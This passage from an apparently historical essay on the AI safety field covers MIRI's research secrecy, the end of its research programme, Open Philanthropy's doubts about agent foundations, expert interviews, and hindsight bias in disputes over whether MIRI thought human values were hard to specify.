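Taylor and Soares also disagreed about how much MIRI's leaders had claimed to know. Taylor remembered Soares telling her that the pieces for general AI were probably already available and that she could work out how to assemble them. Soares remembered saying, in exasperation, that for all anyone knew the missing insights were already in the literature. Taylor amended her post to include his version, but still thought her original interpretation had been reasonable. Neither version suggests that MIRI was hiding a working design.

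Some readers defended the internal secrecy. They said that defense contractors and intelligence agencies routinely keep projects from their own staff, and that an organization may set up its rules too late if it waits until it has a dangerous secret. Taylor answered that this rule concealed only who had a secret project, and that knowing this would tell a rival almost nothing about AI. Researchers could have said that they had a secret project without saying what it was.

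MIRI did not apply the policy to everyone. Evan Hubinger, who joined after an internship at OpenAI, kept his research public by default. He studied how to align machine learning systems, and in 2020 he published a comparison of 11 proposals for doing so. MIRI was willing to publish ideas about the prevailing kind of AI while it kept its own alternative private, which is the opposite of what one would expect if it had mainly feared contributing to machine learning.

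### The end of the programme

At the end of 2019, MIRI described progress on the new research as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the part that had most excited him had largely failed. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left because the work they were suited to was ending. Others tried to rescue it or moved on to different experiments. MIRI did not say how many people were in each group. It expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, partly because it had moved staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic.

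Soares did not suggest that MIRI had stopped because the work was becoming dangerous. The failure also did not make him more favorable to neural networks. He said that MIRI's next projects were unlikely to resemble the research popular elsewhere, and he still wanted the first general AI to have foundations that people could align.

Because of the secrecy, outsiders can't tell which of his three possible causes was right. One forum critic of MIRI's silence had suggested less flattering reasons for it, such as having nothing worth publishing or enjoying having exciting secrets. The same critic complained that MIRI was impoverishing the field by hiding its best work. Another reader was amused to see both complaints in successive paragraphs. The 2020 statement makes it more plausible that MIRI had nothing worth publishing, at least from the main project, but it doesn't establish that the researchers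 were insincere about the danger, since they could have worried about what success would do and then not succeeded.

### A funder with reservations

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and published strong reservations about its research at the same time. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and the funder's technical advisers had assessed five of MIRI's papers. Open Philanthropy tentatively concluded that this kind of research had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other technical work. It gave MIRI more credit for publicizing and clarifying the alignment problem when very few others were paying attention.

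The papers were about what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, the part of agent foundations that tries to give a complete and principled account of how an AI should reason and decide. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, explained his doubts about this research in 2017. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down why MIRI thought it was so important. The best argument they found was that nobody will be able to correct some advanced AI systems after a certain point, that designers without such an account will make many mistakes, and that even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic.

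Soares called this a decent summary but reworded the last step. He was thinking of design choices that look small early on and are very hard to undo. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programs still have security flaws because of that choice. He expected a serious flaw in an AI design to lead more often to a system that didn't work than to a catastrophe.

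The summary that Soares accepted does not mention speeding up AI, which is further evidence that caution was not MIRI's main reason for choosing theory. The summary also dates from before MIRI had to explain why the research had not paid off.

Dewey put the chance that the theory would apply to early advanced AI at about 25%. He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design an AI system or fix a problem in one. For AIXI, the obvious candidate, he found only that two accomplished machine learning researchers considered it a useful source of inspiration. He thought that if the theory was going to apply to advanced AI, some of it should already apply to current systems. Engineers would also have to approximate the ideal, and the approximation might lose the properties that made it attractive.

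He also thought it was a bad sign that so few AI researchers were enthusiastic. Taking this into account, he gave a mature theory about a 20% chance of helping significantly if people did little other alignment research. He considered whether MIRI was just bad at communicating with academics, and thought this was true of decision theory, where he believed MIRI had done good philosophy that most philosophers had overlooked. But AI researchers had taken up other problems that MIRI had proposed, such as building an AI that accepts correction, so poor communication seemed unlikely to explain their lack of interest in the rest.

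Dewey halved his estimate again, to about 10%, because he thought, with roughly 75% confidence, that other research was more promising, especially an approach he took mostly from Christiano. Under this approach, developers would train an AI to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval. The AI could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. It would not have to imitate human judgment perfectly, because even a vague understanding of people is enough to know that they would not approve of being killed. An AI that was roughly right would ask for guidance, and people could then correct its remaining errors. Dewey admitted that this might be much harder if the AI was far more capable than a person.

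He also expected that if a lack of theory was going to cause serious trouble, some of it would appear in weaker systems, where researchers could notice it and respond. Yudkowsky meant his example of the smiling faces to show why they might not get that chance.

Dewey thought a 10% chance was enough reason for somebody to do the research, particularly since other funders were likely to neglect it. He considered MIRI about the right size and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, roughly two-thirds of the support MIRI reported for that year. By then MIRI's largest effort was the engineering programme, so the increase does not show that the funder had become convinced of the value of the mathematics.

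MIRI was evidently not doing mathematics to please Open Philanthropy, which said publicly that it preferred other research. Even when MIRI changed course in 2017, it tried to replace gradient descent and left the approach Dewey favored to others.

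## Interviews, histories and the reliability of memory

Most later accounts come from people defending or attacking work they took part in. Interviewers and historians have less at stake, but they often depend on the same witnesses.

### Seventeen interviews

Euan McLean of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, interviewed 17 experts in the field between March 2023 and February 2024. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) calls his selection pseudo-random. He wanted varied opinions and backgrounds and some seniority, and he chose people he could easily track down. He asked them what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI might cause a catastrophe, what could prevent one, which research would help most, and whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes.

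Nine respondents said that the community had relied too much on theoretical arguments, especially those in Yudkowsky's early essays and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. This was the most common complaint, but McLean found no consensus, and eight people complained of insularity. Most of the nine meant the arguments for worrying about AI. Only four respondents made the same complaint about research, mainly past research, and two of them cited MIRI's use of idealized agents such as AIXI. The evidence most relevant to the choice of theory therefore comes from four people. McLean also warns that the other eight respondents did not necessarily disagree with the nine, since he didn't raise every subject with everyone.

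Nobody then at MIRI took part. McLean approached several of its staff, but none was available, which he considers a serious gap because so many respondents criticized the institute. Evan Hubinger, who had worked there, defended its approach on the grounds that there had been no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Experimental work, he said, "looked way less good three, four years ago", which means about 2019 or 2020. The systems of 2013 were weaker still, so his argument might apply to them with more force. But it is an argument about what would have been sensible in 2013, and he can't testify to what anyone at MIRI was thinking then.

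The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* are also not fully independent of the public dispute. Turner and Ngo were both respondents, and Turner repeated his objection to what Bostrom wrote about reinforcement learning. Using the interviews to confirm Turner's essays therefore means relying partly on Turner himself.

One respondent, Holly Elmore, thought people in AI safety had an unconscious desire for the solution to be technical because they found technical work fun. This is a guess about other people's motives, though it may well be true of some of them. Interviews like these are good evidence of what experts in 2023 thought had gone wrong, but to learn what motivated MIRI in 2013, an interviewer would have to question the people who made the decision and check their answers against documents from that time.

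### What the histories add

Burden et al. worked from publications, whose dates are known. They say deep learning encouraged experimental work by giving researchers a better idea of what advanced AI might look like. This account is close to the agnostic version of the paradigm explanation.

The order of events is consistent with this explanation, but also with others. According to the same chapter, *Superintelligence* and the success of deep learning attracted talent and money at about the same time. Theorists may have changed their minds after looking at neural networks, or they may have carried on as before while newcomers who already knew how to train networks soon outnumbered them. Either way, the published literature would shift towards experiments. MIRI's continued work on agent foundations suggests that the second process explains at least part of the shift.

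Short histories also get details wrong. Burden et al. date MIRI's change of name to 2012, which is a year too early but harmless. They also say the institute's original mission was to build safe advanced AI, which is more misleading because someone who read only their chapter would miss how much the institute changed its mind around 2003.

Sociologists of science ask instead how a community decides what counts as knowledge. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examine career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions, and argue that the community's recruiting and research reinforce each other. Turner's first year in the field may be an example, since he prepared by working through MIRI's reading list and went on to prove theorems. Such studies can help explain how a taste for theory lasted, but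 they are less useful for explaining why MIRI's founders had it to begin with.

The journalists Karen Hao and Sebastian Mallaby have written about the companies, Hao about OpenAI in *Empire of AI* (2025) and Mallaby about Demis Hassabis and DeepMind in *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Both books are more relevant to Ngo's complaint about people who built language models in the name of safety than to MIRI's preference for mathematics. Hao's reporting has one advantage over retrospective interviews, because she spoke to Dario Amodei in 2019. What he told her then about wanting a stronger model to study doesn't depend on his later memory or on knowing that ChatGPT would succeed.

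### "I knew it would happen"

Honest people misremember their own forecasts in a predictable direction. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth showed this in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975). Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of various outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the visits, they asked the same students to recall their estimates, reconstructing any they had forgotten, and to say which events had happened.

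If the students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had, and if they believed it had not happened, a lower one. About two weeks after a visit, 67% of them remembered their forecasts as better than they had been, as did 84% of students questioned several months later.

Those students had no reputation to protect and had to remember only a few months back. People who explain the choices of 2013 are looking back ten years or more, often in the middle of an argument. The bias could affect either side. Someone who now works on language models may remember seeing their promise early, and someone who still thinks alignment is very hard may remember always having thought it was hard for the reasons that now seem right. The experiment concerned probabilities, not reasons, so it doesn't directly show that people misremember why they acted.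 But reasons are at least as easy to reconstruct, and usually nobody wrote down a number to check them against.

### Did MIRI think human values were hard to specify?

A dispute that began in 2023 shows how hard it can be to settle what people used to believe, even when much of what they wrote is online. A common criticism of MIRI is that it thought getting an AI to understand human values would be difficult, and that GPT-4 proved it wrong. People often think Matthew Barnett argued this, but he put a notice at the top of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* saying he had not.

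Barnett agrees that MIRI expected a superintelligent AI to understand what people value, and that it always thought making an AI care about those values would be hard. His claim is about value specification, which he places between the two. It means having a function that people can use to judge a described outcome about as well as an ordinary person would. An AI that merely understands human values doesn't provide this, because it might lie or stay silent. Barnett argues that MIRI considered such a function hard to get, and that GPT-4 nearly supplies one, since anybody can describe an outcome to it and ask whether it is good.

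Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting the right thing into its preferences, and that the complexity of human wishes mattered because it made this harder. He wrote that MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about preferences. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need them, though they were never the main obstacle. Barnett answered that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was refuting.

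The old texts contain support for both of them. In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its center. The building explodes and throws her out. The wish left out nearly everything the person wanted, including that she survive. Nothing in the story suggests the genie would have disobeyed a better wish, so Barnett has good grounds for reading it as a story about specification.

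A 2017 talk by Soares gives him a still better case. Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. The first difficulty, he said, was that Mickey's instructions "left out a bunch of other terms Mickey cares about". He then named two tasks. One was to design a good process for learning values. The other, the only one about making an AI care, was to make sure that the AI really maximizes what this process produces.

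MIRI's technical agenda supports the other side. It warns that an AI "smart enough to figure out the intended goals" isn't enough, because designers must also build it to pursue them. Soares found a similar sentence in the abstract of his paper on value learning, which he took to support his sense that "this isn't hindsight bias". But the agenda also treats specifying the goals as a problem. It calls writing out the operators' full intentions by hand "implausible if not impossible", and suggests that an AI could learn them from examples, much as programs learn to recognize cats. MIRI therefore did not expect programmers to type in human values, but it also thought no one knew how to make the learning work.

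Both sides are right about part of the historical record. MIRI's writers said years before GPT-4 that understanding is not the same as caring. But they also presented specification as a separate unsolved problem, and the phrase "always in every instance" is hard to reconcile with Soares's two tasks.

They may still deny that GPT-4 solves the problem they had in mind. Rob Bensinger pointed out that a very short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good. People have always had access to human judgment, so a machine that equals it may add little. One answer is that a language model can judge millions of outcomes during another system's training, which no person could do. Bensinger and Soares also want a standard that holds up when a very powerful system searches for whatever scores highest on it, and nobody has shown that GPT-4's judgments would hold up in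 that way.

### Small errors and a missing context

Bensinger made several concessions in his reply to *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He called "value specification" a confusingly vague term, and said MIRI had reluctantly adopted it in 2014 for whatever part of alignment would remain once people could make an AI reliably maximize diamonds. He also criticized his own essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, because it seemed to assume that people could give an AI a utility function they had written themselves, which he now thinks is false.

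Someone defending MIRI made a small error of memory about the same essay, citing it as written by a MIRI employee. Bensinger says he posted it before he had ever worked there, and not long after he first learned about the subject. The essay is therefore weaker evidence of MIRI's views than the defender supposed.

Barnett made doubtful use of a remark from 2010. Someone had written that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." Barnett took this as some support for the view that Yudkowsky expected AI to master language only shortly before it became dangerous. Another reader pointed out that the original writer was making a comparison with chess, where only a few decades separated programs that could play legally from programs that beat grandmasters. The remark is about how soon one ability follows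 another, which could be decades, and not about alignment.

Barnett has firmer evidence for the forecast, because Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language abilities so early. The forecast may matter more for the history than the argument about values. Barnett guesses that specifying human values looked hard partly because MIRI expected machines to understand language too late for anyone to use the ability. Researchers who expected this would have had little reason to plan experiments on an AI that can discuss ethics. If the guess is right, a forecast about the order in which abilities would appear influenced which problems researchers chose, which is a form of the paradigm explanation.

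In a 2020 interview, before GPT-4, the philosopher Ben Garfinkel read the old examples in a similar way to Barnett. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he thought they suggested that machines would struggle to understand how to obey nuanced human preferences. He objected that AI systems could already recognize faces and fly helicopters, although nobody can state precisely how to do either. His reading doesn't prove what Yudkowsky meant, but it shows that a careful reader could take the examples that way before language models made the prediction look wrong.

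A year after his post, Barnett said he had not changed his mind but had been careless with his wording. One reviewer of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* was more interested in how defensive the replies had been. The reviewer, who was over 40, could easily list times they had changed their mind in adolescence but struggled to think of any from their twenties and thirties, and suspected that this kind of forgetting was common.

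### The charge that people play down old assumptions

In a 2023 forum answer, a writer who had joined LessWrong's alignment discussions in 2019 accused many people there of forgetting, or deliberately minimizing, what they used to think the problem was. The writer's example was an essay by Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov about household robots that break things because their reward function doesn't mention those things. The writer predicted that if someone built a robot by 2029 that cleaned well, avoided breaking vases and let its owner switch it off, many readers would say they had never considered this the hard part. The writer asked why almost nobody had said so at the time.

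Someone produced an older comment that came close. According to the comment, research that stops today's robots from breaking vases but fails for very intelligent systems might even make the safety problem worse. The writer replied that this was a demand for solutions that keep working as AI improves, not a prediction that the household version would be easy.

In a more revealing answer, Shah wrote that when he entered the field in late 2017, he thought the task was to "construct a utility function for an AI system to optimize", which he said was clearly wrong in hindsight. He had also expected that ordinary deep learning would not lead to general AI. He began to reconsider in June 2018, when OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, did far better than he thought such simple methods could. Shah held the maximizer picture together with low expectations of neural networks, so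 it is difficult to say how much influence either had by itself. Like Turner, he arrived years after MIRI had made its choice. He added that his summary made his views sound tidier than they had been, and that he had continued some projects partly because he likes to finish what he starts and needed to write a thesis.

Paul Christiano invited readers to judge him by what he wrote between 2014 and 2020. He then looked up forecasts he had shared in the fall of 2018, in which he gave a 7.5% chance that training on short tasks would produce transformative AI by 2028. He gave another 7.5% chance that it would produce capable enough models by then, but that engineering problems would delay their effects. He concluded that he had taken the possibility seriously, but admitted that he had expected training on long tasks to matter more than it had so far. He also said that thinking about a utility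 function that would be safe to optimize had been a useful exercise, although by 2015 he no longer considered it directly relevant. Even with the documents to consult, he expected his reading of his own past to be "very biased for obvious reasons".

### Weighing the sources

A text written at the time should usually count for more than a later recollection, because its writer didn't know how things would turn out. Bensinger applied this rule to his own side when he said that MIRI's staff would convince more people by discussing the quotations in detail than by insisting on what they used to believe. A newcomer who has just read an old essay may also know its contents better than its author does, although the author is better placed to know what he meant.

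Documents from the period were still written with an audience in mind. Shah warned against taking the stated motives of old conference papers too literally, because reviewers disliked talk of general AI. He had heard of one reviewer who called a paper technically solid but wanted to reject it because it was motivated by the safety of general AI. A paper about a robot and a vase may therefore come from someone whose real worry was superintelligence. Informal comments have less of this problem, but they lose more of their meaning when people quote them alone, as the 2010 remark did.

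Statements deserve extra weight when they went against the speaker's interests at the time. Bensinger gained nothing by calling MIRI's terminology confusing, nor did Jessica Taylor by writing that she had mostly neglected the agenda she was supposed to lead. But a researcher who has moved on to new work may have something to gain from disparaging the old. Turner's regret about his theorems hurts him in one way, but it also helps the case for shard theory.

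Silence is the hardest evidence to use. Yudkowsky says that nobody at MIRI wrote a disclaimer about language models in advance because nobody there foresaw GPT-4, and this is reasonable, since people don't guard against misreadings they can't imagine. How much a silence reveals depends on how likely the person was to speak:

weight of silence = P(no mention, if the person held the view) / P(no mention, if they did not)

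Suppose that someone who avoided machine learning for fear of speeding up AI would mention that fear 80% of the time when asked to explain their research, and that someone without this motive would mention it 10% of the time. If the person doesn't mention it, the odds that fear was the motive fall to 0.2 / 0.9, or about 22%, of what they were. Now suppose that the questions were about other things and an editor cut the record, so that the chances of a mention are only 20% and 5%. The odds then fall only to 0.8 / 0.95, or about 84%, of what they were, so the omission is very weak evidence against the motive.

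The October 2013 transcript is closer to the second case, while Soares's silence about speeding up AI in his 2017 exchange with Daniel Dewey is closer to the first.
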